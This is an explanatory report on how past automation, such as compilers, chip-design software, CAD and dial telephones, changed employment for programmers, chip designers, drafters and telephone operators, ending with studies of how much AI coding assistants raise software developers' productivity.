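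Relabelling clearly affects the number of people counted as programmers. The Census Bureau had three computer occupations in 1970 and twelve in 2010, and Beckhusen describes how categories split and merged in between. Ensmenger's website attributes part of the decline after 2000 to such changes. Counts by job title are unreliable even within one year. In 2025 the household survey found 352,000 full-time programmers, but the bureau's employment tables gave only 110,800 programmer jobs. Households describe their own work, so many people who call themselves programmers probably count as developers in the employment tables. Crane and Soto's finding that most developers write code supports this explanation.

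Adding the two groups together avoids most of this problem. The total was the same in 2010 as in 2000, then grew by about half by 2019. The census compilation, which comes from a different survey, also shows no growth between 2000 and 2010 and a rise of 57% by 2019. The number of people who make software therefore grew a good deal, whatever their titles, though the household figures may overstate the growth. Hashrocket's *Extracting programmer employment data from BLS* gives counts from the bureau's survey of employers, in which developers and programmers together rose 19% between 2012 and 2018, compared with 41% in the household survey. Some people in other computer jobs may have started to call themselves software developers.

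Offshoring is harder to test because these surveys leave out workers abroad, but the timing of the job losses helps. The number of programmers fell by 29% between 2000 and 2003, when the technology bubble burst, while the number of developers hardly changed. No new programming tool of those years could plausibly have removed so many jobs so quickly. A recession that led employers to cut routine coding, followed by offshoring and new job titles as business recovered, fits the figures better. Automation alone would probably have caused a slower decline that continued through the 2010s, but the number of programmers stayed between about 400,000 and 450,000 throughout that decade, even as libraries and other tools kept improving.

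Programmers' pay didn't collapse either. Between 2000 and 2019, median pay rose by about 13% for programmers and 18% for developers, after adjusting for a rise in consumer prices of a little under 50%. The programmers' figure may overstate individual programmers' gains, because the median rises when the lowest-paid people leave, even if nobody gets a raise. Programmers' median pay rose 13% between 2000 and 2003, when more than a quarter of the jobs disappeared. Beckhusen also found that programmers were among the oldest workers in computing in 2014, with around 20% over 54, so employers may have been hiring few young ones.

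### Two readings of the record

The usual explanation for why earlier tools did not replace programmers comes from *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986). It separates the essential work of software, devising an exact structure of data and rules, from the accidental work of expressing that structure in a language a machine can run. Brooks argues that the hard part is specifying, designing and testing the structure. Earlier tools had mostly removed accidental work, and Brooks predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement within ten years. A tool that did all the accidental work instantly would bring such a gain only if that work took up at least 90% of the total time.

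The FORTRAN paper supports Brooks's distinction, but also shows that the shares of accidental and essential work can change. In 1957 Backus and colleagues wrote that planning a solution was often a small job compared with coding it. Most of the work was accidental in Brooks's sense, which is why one tool could save so much. As compilers improved, deciding what to build became a larger share of the work. This explains why programmers became more like the people the statistics call developers, but not why there were so many more of them, since a small elite could have done the harder work that remained.

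After interviewing programmers and their managers, the sociologist Philip Kraft argued in *Programmers and Managers* (1977) that managers were reorganising programming so that they would need fewer skilled, expensive workers and could control them more closely. *A book review*, by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, quotes Kraft's view that technology didn't dictate the change. Kraft's evidence included structured programming, which limits the forms that a program's logic can take, the reuse of "canned" programs, and teams with a strict hierarchy under a chief programmer. If Kraft was right, programming should have split into a few designers and many cheap, replaceable coders.

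The software engineer Robert Glass, in *The Plot to Deskill Software Engineering*, replies that most of this turned out to be untrue. Software became more complex, and managers never gained the control over maintenance that Kraft expected. The pay figures mostly support Glass, since deskilled programmers' pay should have fallen behind other workers' pay. The consultant Roger Clarke says the languages of the 1970s demanded less skill from programmers, but this didn't lower pay across the occupation.

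Kraft still seems right that separating design from coding makes it easier for a company to move the coding elsewhere. American statistics would then show well-paid developers and fewer programmers, as they do, while the cheaper coders would appear in another country's figures. Brooks's account better fits the total number of jobs in the United States, but Kraft's helps explain which jobs left. Neither is a safe guide to the effects of AI agents. Brooks's argument assumes that tools leave specification, design and testing to people, but developers already use agents for parts of all three.

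### The growth in demand for computing

Between 1980 and 2000 the number of programmers and developers grew more than fourfold. Each of them was probably also producing more, so total output probably grew even faster. Better programming tools explain some of this growth, because they made software cheaper and demand may have been elastic. But hardware was also getting much cheaper, and many people were buying their first computers. The share of American households with a computer rose from 8% in 1984 to 85% in 2014. These new computer owners would have wanted software even if programming tools had stopped improving in 1980.

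The employment record can't separate these causes. Programming jobs grew for decades alongside very large gains in coding productivity, such as those from compilers, and forecasts based only on what the tools could do were repeatedly wrong. This doesn't show that the tools created the jobs, since tools kept improving in the decade after 2000 while the total number of jobs didn't grow.

The totals also show little about what happened to individual programmers. In Santa Clara County, in Silicon Valley, the number of programmers and developers rose from 47,667 in 2000 to 52,260 in 2010, but the number born in the United States fell from 19,398 to 15,312. Some of the US-born programmers who left may have been promoted, moved away or retired, and others may have lost their jobs and never programmed again. Yearly head counts can't distinguish between these outcomes, either for them or for the assembly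 programmers of the 1950s.

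## What happened to chip designers when design software took over circuit drawing?

Design software took over more of a chip designer's original job than compilers took from programmers. In the early 1970s, people drew every transistor and wire on a chip. By the mid-1990s, programs drew large parts of most digital chips, and many engineers wrote code describing what the circuits should do. The chip industry estimates that one designer's output rose 300-fold between 1990 and 2009. Companies seem to have used most of that gain to design bigger chips rather than employ fewer designers, and a growing share of the work went into checking the designs.

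### Drawing chips by hand

Intel's 4004 processor of 1971 had 2,300 transistors. For a chip of that kind, an engineer worked out the logic and drew a pencil schematic, a diagram of the transistors and their connections. A layout designer then drafted the shapes that would form those transistors and wires on each layer of the silicon. Electronic Design's *From CAD To CAE To EDA, Design Tools Have Wrestled With Complexity* (2002) begins its history of the trade with drafting tables and rubylith, a red film that people cut by hand to make the pattern for a mask.

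Computers first took over recording and checking the drawings. By 1966, IBM engineers were entering circuit modules on graphical displays, and software checked them for errors and converted them into mask patterns (Computer History Museum, *1966*). Intel's layout designers entered their shapes into computers during the 1970s because paper drawings had become too complicated to maintain, but people still decided where everything went, according to *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel* (Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2016), a history by four people who worked on the company's chips and design tools.

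Finding mistakes soon became harder than drawing circuits. Intel's engineers could simulate the electrical behaviour of only a few hundred transistors at a time. In 1978 they wrote a FORTRAN program that simulated the logic of a whole chip, the 8087, from its schematics. For the 80286 processor of 1982, which had 134,000 transistors, they wrote the model first, as RTL code, and then translated it by hand into schematics. They simulated both versions to check that they matched at every clock cycle, and had to make every later change in both.

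When design software took over circuit drawing, the engineer's job split in two. Logic designers concentrated on whether the circuit did the right thing, and circuit designers concentrated on transistor sizes, voltages and delays.

### Automatic placement and wiring

Intel began designing the 80386, a chip with 275,000 transistors, in 1982. For its control logic, the team stopped drawing each gate individually and used standard cells, which are predrawn gates that fit together in rows. A computer could then handle the layout by arranging thousands of cells to keep the wires short and connecting them.

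The placement program, TimberWolf, came from the University of California, Berkeley. It used simulated annealing, which starts with some arrangement of cells and keeps trying random changes. The program keeps changes that improve the layout, but it also accepts some that make it worse so that it doesn't get stuck with a mediocre arrangement. It accepts these less and less often as it goes on. Another program then drew the wires in the channels between the rows.

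Before this, a layout designer drew every gate and wire in these blocks. Afterwards, layout designers concentrated on the parts where hand work was still worthwhile, mainly the data path, which does the arithmetic, and the circuits around the edge that connect the chip to the outside world. They were still drawing data paths for the 1993 Pentium, which had 3.1 million transistors. They had been using a new editing program in the old way, shape by shape, so their output tripled within weeks when Intel gave them better tools and some basic training. Gelsinger and colleagues don't report how many layout designers Intel employed before or after.

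### Logic synthesis

The next processor, the 486 of 1989, had 1.2 million transistors, over four times as many as the 386. About 100 people eventually worked on the design. Without new tools the team would have had to be much larger, and managers doubted that Intel could afford, find, train and manage one of that size. They decided instead to build software that would turn RTL code into a finished layout without anybody drawing a schematic.

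The synthesis software worked in stages:

1. It read the RTL code and split the circuit at its memory elements, which left blocks of pure logic.
2. It simplified the logic in each block. For example, "open the valve if the button is pressed and the tank is full, or if the timer has run out and the tank is full" takes three gates. "Open the valve if the tank is full, and either the button is pressed or the timer has run out" means the same and takes two.
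3. It replaced the simplified logic with real gates from the cell library.
4. Other programs estimated the delays, adjusted the gate sizes, and placed and wired the cells.

Before synthesis software, engineers read the RTL and worked out a network of gates that did the same thing. Afterwards, they wrote the RTL and specified how quickly signals had to arrive, and the software found the gates. Gelsinger and colleagues write that logic designers "have become programmers". Intel had to invent a stricter language for these designers because ordinary programming languages couldn't describe hardware exactly enough.

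Many designers resisted the software because they didn't want to give up their habits or their control over details. Every project team also wanted its own special cells, which made managing the shared cell library one of the most political jobs at Intel. The company used synthesis only for the 486's control logic, and people still designed the data path by hand. Part of the labour moved into toolmaking when the head of microprocessor development transferred 15 unfilled engineering positions from the design budget to the department that built the software.

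Other companies ran similar projects in the 1980s, and at the end of the decade suppliers such as Synopsys, founded in 1986, began selling synthesis software to the whole industry. Gelsinger and colleagues credit this way of working with the spread of "fabless" companies, which design chips and pay someone else to make them. If they are right, synthesis removed one of chip designers' main tasks but also created new employers for them.

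The Intel history is the clearest account of how the tools affected people's work, but it was written by people who helped build the tools and who warn that their memories may contain errors. They describe a company that used software to avoid hiring, and the people it never hired would not appear in any count of lost jobs.

### Reusing ready-made blocks

With synthesis, engineers still had to write RTL for every part of a chip. In the 1990s companies increasingly reused finished blocks, such as a processor core or a memory controller, either from their own earlier chips or from suppliers that licensed them. Engineers call these blocks "IP", for intellectual property. For the reused parts, a designer chose a block, set its options, connected it and checked that it worked with its neighbours, instead of writing RTL. Blocks do for chips roughly what libraries do for software. Hamid (2012),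 who worked for a maker of verification tools, reports in *Design Reuse without Verification Reuse Is Useless* that by 2012 blocks could make up more than 90% of a chip's gates.

### Output per designer

The best-known estimates of designers' output come from the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), the chip industry's joint forecast of the technology it would need. For *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Design* (2001), the industry group asked the market research firm Gartner/Dataquest to measure output per designer in 1990 and estimate how much each later change had raised it. The table uses the updated list of changes in *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2011 Edition Design* (2011). A designer-year is one year of one designer's work, and a gate is about four transistors. The last column is calculated from the one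 before it.

| Year | What changed | Gates per designer-year | Designer-years per million gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Starting point: design in RTL | 4,000 | 250 |
| 1993 | Design teams do their own automatic placement and wiring | 5,550 | 180 |
| 1995 | One engineer takes a block from RTL to layout | 9,090 | 110 |
| 1997 | Reuse of small blocks (under 75,000 gates) | 40,000 | 25 |
| 1999 | Reuse of large blocks (up to 1 million gates) | 56,000 | 18 |
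| 2001 | Integrated tools from synthesis to layout | 91,000 | 11 |
| 2003 | Integrated verification tools | 125,000 | 8 |
| 2005 | Modelling above the level of RTL | 200,000 | 5 |
| 2007 | Reuse of very large blocks (over 1 million gates) | 600,000 | 1.7 |
| 2009 | Many identical processor cores on a chip | 1,200,000 | 0.8 |

Reuse accounts for more of the increase than better tools do. The three reuse steps together multiply output by about 18, and repeating identical cores doubles it again. Everything else in the table multiplies it by about 8. The figures must count reused gates as output, or reuse could not raise them this much, so a designer in 2009 was not creating 300 times as much new circuitry as a designer in 1990. But the series starts after the move to RTL, so it leaves out whatever designers gained when they stopped drawing schematics by hand.

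These figures were modelled by an industry body, and some look like old forecasts rather than measurements. In 2001 ITRS predicted 125,000 gates for 2003 and 200,000 for 2005. Ten years later it printed the same numbers for those years, with different names for the tools responsible. It had also moved the expected arrival of the "intelligent testbench" from 2003 to 2012, with the same predicted gain of 37.5%.

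Other estimates differ enormously. A Japanese roadmap group put output in 1999 at 360,000 gates per designer-year for new logic and 720,000 for reused logic, about 6 and 12 times the ITRS figure for that year. Foster (2017), in *Trends in Functional Verification*, reported a 100,000-fold rise in design productivity since 1985, based on the numbers of design-tool licences in use and transistors produced. Factories make millions of copies of some designs, so a measure based on production probably reflects sales more than designers' work. All the estimates show a large rise in output per designer, but the exact multiple is unknown.

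### The design productivity gap

In the 1990s the chip industry worried that designers' productivity was growing too slowly. William Spencer, who had led the industry's research consortium SEMATECH, described a "design productivity crisis" in *Engines of Progress* (Spencer and Seitz, 1997). The complexity of chips was growing about 60% a year and designers' productivity about 20%. After ten years at those rates, chips would have been 110 times as complex and designers six times as productive, so filling a chip would have taken a team about 18 times as large. *Why the design productivity gap never happened* (Foster, 2013) quotes SEMATECH's warning with manufacturing capability growing more slowly, at 40% a year, which implies a team about five times as large. The industry's technology roadmap, ITRS, used the term "design productivity gap" for the difference between the number of transistors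 factories could supply each year and the number designers could put to good use.

ITRS also modelled the cost of designing a chip by multiplying the designer-years it needs by the yearly cost of a designer, including overheads and software. Its example for 2001 was a handheld computer chip with 3 million gates. At 91,000 gates per designer-year, the design took about 33 designer-years at roughly $460,000 each, or about $15 million. At the 1990 rate of 4,000 gates per designer-year, it would have taken 750 designer-years and cost $342 million. The example for 2011 had 48.9 million gates. Its hardware design cost $25.7 million with the new tools and methods, and would have cost about $7.7 billion without them.

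The $7.7 billion is hypothetical, since no company would have paid that much to design a chip for a portable gadget. The model implies about 12,000 designer-years of work without the improvements and 41 with them, but the jobs to do that extra work never existed. Companies would have made simpler chips, as ITRS acknowledged when it warned that designs might have to offer less. The numbers also supported ITRS's argument that the industry spent too little on design tools compared with manufacturing. At a design conference, several people complained that a widely shown ITRS slide of design costs relied on one company's inputs and a single design, according to Design & Reuse's *DAC 2011* (2011).

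Siemens' *Out of the verification crisis* expands on Foster's explanation for why the industry never felt the gap, crediting steady improvement in design software and a growing market in reusable blocks. Siemens sells design software and so has an interest in crediting it, but the explanation is plausible because the ITRS figures give reuse an even larger role. It also fits the two ITRS example chips. Between 2001 and 2011 the number of gates rose 16-fold, while the labour needed to design them rose only from 33 to 41 designer-years.

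### From drawing to checking

A growing share of chip engineers now checks designs instead of creating them. The work of drawing a circuit grows roughly in proportion to its size, but the number of situations in which it could fail grows much faster. A simple circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and testing a billion of them every second would take almost 600 years. Verification engineers therefore have to decide which cases matter, write tests for them and find the cause when a test fails.

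Software also took over some of the work of checking designs. For the Pentium, Intel built a program that proved mathematically that hand-drawn schematics matched the RTL, so engineers no longer had to write tests for that. But the proof only compared two descriptions of the circuit. The company still relied mainly on simulation to check that the RTL did what people wanted, and simulation used more than 80% of Intel's design computing.

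In 2001, microprocessor teams already had twice as many verification engineers as design engineers, according to ITRS. The best later evidence comes from surveys that Siemens commissions from the Wilson Research Group. Siemens' *Part 8* reports from the 2022 survey that the average peak number of design engineers on a chip project had grown 2.7% a year since 2007, while the number of verification engineers had grown 6.2% a year. Over 15 years, that is about 50% more design engineers and two and a half times as many verification engineers. By 2022 projects had about equal numbers of each, though processor projects often had five verification engineers for every design engineer.

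Designers themselves spent 49% of their time on verification. If verification engineers spent all their time on it, and the two groups were the same size throughout a project, about three-quarters of their combined hours went into verification. Verification's share of the project schedule is lower and has been steadier. It was 53% in 2018, little changed since 2012, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *The Weather Report*, and roughly half in Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026). Projects seem to have added people to do verification rather than given it a larger share of the schedule.

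Design teams grew so slowly that the change was easy to miss from one survey to the next. Semiconductor Engineering's *Productivity Keeping Pace With Complexity* described team sizes in the 2020 survey as essentially flat, although designs had grown and design times had shortened.

Siemens sells verification tools, so it benefits if companies see verification as a problem. It leaves its customer list out of the survey sample to limit bias, according to Siemens' *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024). It also changed how it recruits respondents in 2024, so comparisons with earlier years are unreliable. The 2024 and 2026 surveys used the same method, and the share of chip projects that got a working chip from the first production run fell from 14.4% in 2024 to 5% in 2026, according to Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026). The 5% figure represents only about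 16 of the 320 chip respondents. Still, most projects now need at least one expensive correction, so the extra verification staff have not kept up with the growing difficulty of the work.

Some labour also moved from circuit design to software. Modern chips need a lot of software to be usable, and in the ITRS model this software cost more to develop than the hardware from 2007 to 2010. In 2011 it added $14.1 million to the example chip's hardware cost of $25.7 million. Some of the money that better design tools saved therefore probably went to programmers.

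### Did the industry need fewer designers?

The total number of chip designers depends on how many people each chip needs and how many chips companies design. The roadmaps and surveys cover only the first, and suggest that teams stayed about the same size or grew despite the large rise in output per designer. World chip sales rose from about $150 billion in 1995, according to Spencer and Seitz, to $547 billion in 2021, according to Siemens, which is about double after inflation. But sales don't show how many chips were designed, because one successful design can sell hundreds of millions of copies. Official American statistics don't help much either, because they have no separate category for chip designers.

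Research spending across the chip industry also shows no sign that better tools reduced the need for skilled people. Moore's law is the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, estimates that keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The pace had hardly changed, so each researcher was contributing far less to it, despite having much better software. The estimate is the industry's research spending divided by the pay of highly skilled workers, not a head count. It also includes research on manufacturing, so it doesn't show how many of the additional people designed circuits.

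As with programming, this evidence doesn't show that the tools created the jobs. Factories kept making transistors cheaper, which would have increased demand for chips whatever happened to design tools. But designing a chip with millions of transistors by hand would have been too expensive, so the cheaper transistors would have been of little use without the software. Each made the other more valuable, and the records can't show how many design jobs either would have produced alone.

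The averages also show little about what happened to the layout designers who drew gates and wires in the 1970s. Some moved to data paths and other circuits that software handled badly, as happened at Intel. Others may have retired or left the industry, but there seem to be no figures on how many did. The engineers who wrote RTL had an easier time because they could move into verification as it grew. Suppliers now sell AI agents for verification too, so today's designers can't count on moving into that work.

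## What happened to drafters, machinists and telephone operators?

Programmers and chip designers kept the work their tools did not automate, and that work kept growing. In some other occupations, the tools let other people do the work. Drafters are the closest comparison, because they worked alongside engineers and software took over their main task.

### Drafters and computer-aided design

Drafters turn designs into the exact drawings that factories and builders follow. When drawings were made by hand, an engineer sketched a part, a drafter drew it to scale from several sides and added the dimensions, and a colleague checked the sheet. If the engineer moved a hole, the drafter had to redraw it in every view. Computer-aided design (CAD) moved this work to a screen. The first commercial systems, from around 1970, cost too much for most offices, but AutoCAD, released in 1982, ran on a personal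 computer. At first drafters mostly used CAD to make the same drawings faster. From the late 1980s, newer programs stored a part as a three-dimensional model and produced the drawings from it, so moving a hole in the model updated every view.

Three-dimensional modeling probably mattered more for jobs than faster drawing did. An engineer has to decide where each hole in a part goes anyway, and once that decision is in the model, much of the drawing is done. Engineers and architects therefore took over much of the work they used to hand to drafters. Drafters kept the work that a model doesn't do, such as applying a client's drawing standards or coordinating the plans for a building's pipes, wiring and structure.

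The United States had somewhat more than 300,000 drafters in the mid-1980s, about 300,000 in the mid-1990s, about 250,000 just before the 2008 recession and about 200,000 in the 2010s. These are rounded official counts, and the job categories changed around 2000, so the downward trend is more reliable than any single figure. The total number of jobs grew from 150.6 million in 2006 (Monthly Labor Review, *Employment by occupation*, 2007) to 170.3 million in 2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Employment Projections*, 2026).

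Drafting jobs declined over about 30 years, and the sharpest drop came when construction collapsed after 2008, not when a new kind of CAD appeared. Employers may have used the recession to make a change that the tools had already made possible, as they may have done with programmers after 2000.

Drafters' pay roughly kept up with inflation between 2008 and 2024, with the median rising from the mid-$40,000s to about $65,000, while the median for all workers rose slightly faster than inflation. Comparable pay figures don't go back to the time before CAD, when drafters worked at drawing boards. There seems to be no study that followed individual drafters, so it isn't clear how many became CAD specialists or engineering designers and how many left the field.

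### Machinists and programmed machine tools

Machinists cut metal parts to exact sizes on lathes and milling machines. On a hand-operated machine, the machinist read the drawing, chose the speed and depth of each cut, and guided the tool by turning handwheels. In 1952 engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology demonstrated a milling machine that followed instructions on punched tape. By the 1970s manufacturers were building computers into the machines to store and run the program. A program written once could then guide the tool for every part, replacing much of the skill that machinists had used to guide it by hand.

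Machinists' work became more demanding if they wrote or corrected the machine's program themselves, but if a specialist wrote it in an office, they might do little more than load the metal and watch. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, cite a study of American valve-makers in which new computerised equipment raised the skills that machine operators needed and moved them from routine to more abstract work. Those plants also changed how they managed their staff to support the new skills, so the equipment alone may not have had this effect.

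### Telephone operators and the dial

Telephone operators had a narrower job than drafters or machinists. In 1920 an operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. About 4% of young, white, American-born working women did this, mostly for AT&T, then the largest employer in the United States. Dial telephones let callers connect local calls themselves, because each turn of the dial sent electrical pulses that set switches at the exchange. Converting a city to dial took two or three years of preparation, but the changeover itself took a few minutes.

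Cities switched to dial service at different times, which let Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) estimate the effects in *Answering the Call of Automation*. Using the censuses from 1910 to 1940, they compared 261 cities of up to 100,000 people that got dial service before 1940 with about 2,600 that didn't. When a city switched, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%.

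Women often changed their names when they married, so Feigenbaum and Gross used genealogists' online family trees to trace about 27,000 operators from one census to the next. They compared them with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods. Ten years later, operators whose city had changed over to dial were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators, a fall of about a third. Operators over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have a job, and those who still worked were about 10 points more likely to be in a lower-paid occupation than before. Younger operators were less affected, partly because many would have left anyway, with turnover at AT&T as high as 40% a year.

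Women who grew up after the changeover did much better. Their employment rate barely changed, although cities had lost operator jobs for about 0.7% of young women. More of them became secretaries and typists, whose pay was similar, or waitresses, who earned less. The youngest workers were the most likely to end up in lower-paid work. The estimates are imprecise. A fall in employment as large as the loss of operator jobs is just inside the margin of error, and wages could have risen or fallen by up to 10% without being detected. Still, there is no sign in the study that later cohorts were hurt nearly as much as the older operators.

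Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before, which Feigenbaum and Gross interpret as new work of the kind Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory predicts. Cheaper telephone calls don't explain the recovery, because AT&T often raised its rates after a changeover. But in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, employment fell after changeovers, so the recovery seems to have depended on other employers being able to hire.

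Nationally, the change was much slower. The telephone industry employed about 135,000 operators in 1920, 182,000 in 1930 and 153,000 in 1940, because the network was growing while AT&T converted it piece by piece. The company finished only in 1978. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the delay to how closely operators' work was tied to nearly everything else AT&T did, and to automatic switching being profitable only in larger markets. National totals can therefore rise for years while a job disappears in one city after another. They also don't show changes in who did the work. Young, white, American-born women made up 69% of the industry's operators in 1920 and 28% in 1940. One likely reason is that automated exchanges still needed operators for long-distance calls, information and emergencies, and that work required more experience.

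### Current workers or newcomers

A firm that needs fewer people can dismiss some or hire fewer. *What happens to workers at firms that automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025) looks at the people already employed. A 2020 draft with the same title (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020) uses Dutch firms' reports of their spending on outside automation services, such as self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service. The economists counted a firm as automating when this spending was at least three times its usual share of costs. Of 35,567 firms, 10,422 had such a year between 2000 and 2016. Because the firms automated at different times, the economists could estimate how automation affected workers who had been at a firm for at least three years.

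These workers became more likely to leave. On average they lost 9% of one year's earnings over five years, because they worked fewer days, not because their daily wages were lower. Benefits made up only part of the loss, and some older workers retired early. Losses were largest for older workers, those with a middle level of education and those at smaller firms. Some workers may have lost much more than the average, which would also be about 9% if one worker in eleven lost a whole year's pay and the rest lost nothing.

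Large investments in computers caused no such losses. A likely reason is that a computer is often a tool for the worker, while a self-service checkout does the cashier's task. *Automatic Reaction*, an earlier version of the study by Bessen, Goos and colleagues, found that automation's effects were more gradual than those of mass layoffs and that it displaced far fewer people. The Public Policy Institute (2025), at a Lisbon business school, reports that employment at automating firms with fewer than 500 workers fell about 20% after four years, while larger firms showed no significant change.

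Newcomers to the labour market were hurt more in Germany. Dauth and colleagues studied industrial robots in 402 counties from 1994 to 2014. They had robot numbers only for whole industries, so they estimated each county's exposure from its mix of industries. Counties with many car factories counted as highly exposed, because the car industry added more than 100 robots per thousand workers. Highly exposed counties lost manufacturing jobs but gained about as many in services. An earlier version of the paper, *Adjusting to Robots*, attributes the whole loss of manufacturing jobs to fewer openings for young people entering the labour market.

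Workers already in German factories became more likely to stay with their employer, often in a new and better-paid role. The minority who had to leave their plant lost a good deal of income. Young people in exposed counties shifted from vocational training towards university, so some may have ended up better off.

The Dutch and German results conflict less than they seem to. The Dutch study followed people who already had jobs, so it missed young people whom the firms never hired. It also covered every kind of automation, while the German study covered only robots. Institutions probably matter too, since job losses in Germany were concentrated in areas with weaker unions. In the United States, Acemoglu and Restrepo used a similar method and found that robots reduced both employment and wages. Raymond and Dillon think firms' early response to AI coding assistants looks more like the German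 pattern.

### How fast occupations shrink

In 2022 Michael Handel reviewed, for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 27 occupations that well-known writers on automation had cited as at risk from robots and AI. Total employment in them grew 7.5% between 2008 and 2018, a little faster than in all occupations and close to the 7.8% that the bureau had forecast. Of the 669 occupations that Handel could follow from 1999 to 2018, only 15%, which held 9% of the jobs, shrank by a quarter or more per decade.

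The forecasts were much worse for some individual occupations than for the group.

| Occupation | Forecast change in jobs, 2008–18 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| All occupations | +10% | +7% |
| Interpreters and translators | +22% | +49% |
| Customer service representatives | +18% | +32% |
| Personal financial advisers | +30% | +30% |
| Reservation and ticket agents | +8% | −21% |
| Computer programmers | −3% | −41% |
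| Telemarketers | −11% | −51% |

Relabelling probably explains part of the fall in the number of programmers. Ticket agents lost work once travellers could book online, much as operators had lost work to callers and drafters to engineers. Financial advisers faced competition from programs that manage investments, but Handel suggests that cheaper advice may have attracted clients who could never have afforded an adviser. An occupation seems most likely to shrink when a tool lets its customers or colleagues do the work themselves, and most likely to grow when lower costs bring in new customers and people still do part of the job.

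Handel gives several reasons why occupations tend to decline slowly. Employers often change what a job involves instead of abolishing it, and a growing population needs more of most things. Employers can also leave posts empty when people leave. If careers last 40 years and workers' ages are evenly spread, 2.5% of an occupation retires each year, so it could shrink by a quarter in a decade without dismissals. The number of drafters fell more slowly than that, so employers could have made the whole cut by hiring fewer young people. In a city that had just got dial telephones, operator jobs disappeared too quickly for turnover to absorb the cuts, even at 40% a year, and the women who held those jobs were worse off.

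In its August 2026 projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics cites Handel's review as evidence that technology changes occupations gradually. It also warns that its methods probably won't give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than in the past. That warning matters for software developers because AI keeps extending to new tasks, including some that displaced workers might otherwise move to. Dial telephones and CAD each took over a particular kind of work, which gave people time to move to something else.

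## How much more do software developers produce with AI?

Whether software developers end up like drafters or financial advisers depends partly on how much more each developer can produce with AI. Since 2022, researchers have tried to measure this with randomised trials, company records and surveys. The results range from a 19% slowdown in one trial to a 45-fold rise in code per engineer at Anthropic, largely because the studies measure different things. At companies that use AI agents, the gain in finished software is probably between 20% and 100%, and it is larger at companies that build AI.

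### Trials of coding assistants, 2022 to 2024

The first well-known experiment tested GitHub Copilot in 2022, when it only suggested code as people typed. Sida Peng and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers, gave a random group of them Copilot, and asked everyone to write the same small web server in JavaScript. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that the Copilot group finished 55.8% faster and that less experienced programmers gained more. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 21% to 89%. Everyone worked alone and started from an empty file, so the result is weak evidence of how much Copilot helps in a normal week at a company.

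Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) studied developers during their normal work. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large company gave a coding assistant to a random subset of 4,867 developers. Those who used it completed 26% more pull requests, with a confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review and, if they accept it, merge into the shared code. Estimates for the individual companies ranged from 10% to 30%, according to SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by economists at Stanford.

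Less experienced developers were again more likely to use the assistant and gained more from it, probably because it supplied knowledge that experienced developers already had. At Microsoft the gains were larger for people with short tenure, in junior grades, or with low output before the trial. These estimates are still the best causal ones for ordinary companies, but they are for tools that agents have since overtaken.

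### METR's trials

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, ran its first productivity trial from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced contributors to large open-source projects listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, most of them an hour or two long. For each task, METR randomly chose whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Afterwards the developers still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

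In *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering*, Giray, Demirörs and colleagues (2025) summarise the cause of the slowdown as effort shifting from coding to prompting, waiting and reviewing. The developers also knew their projects well, so AI had less to teach them. The exact figure comes from 16 people using the tools of early 2025. The gap between how much developers thought AI helped and its measured effect matters more for later research, because much of it asks developers how much AI helps. Giray and colleagues surveyed 204 practitioners in 2025 and found that most of their teams had no objective measure of productivity.

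METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

Developers' growing reluctance to work without AI made this trial less reliable. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers too. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

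A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if developers hold back a few tasks that AI would speed up greatly. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours with or without AI, and a tenth that takes two hours with AI and twenty without. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, but if the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the measured effect is zero. METR therefore treats its results as a probable lower bound and as very weak evidence of the size of the gain, though it thinks only a minority of developers and tasks were missing.

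METR has since tried cheaper methods. In one, METR (2026) collected 5,305 records of sessions in which seven of its staff used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work. Dividing that estimate by the time the staff actually spent gave a ratio of 1.5 to 13, depending on the person. The model's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of human estimates, but METR had only 34 human estimates for comparison. METR regards the result as an upper limit, since people choose tasks that suit AI and do some that they would otherwise have skipped.

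Epoch AI, a research institute, applied a similar method to 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of their working days contained work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. On three-quarters of their working days, the work would have taken less than 12 hours without AI.

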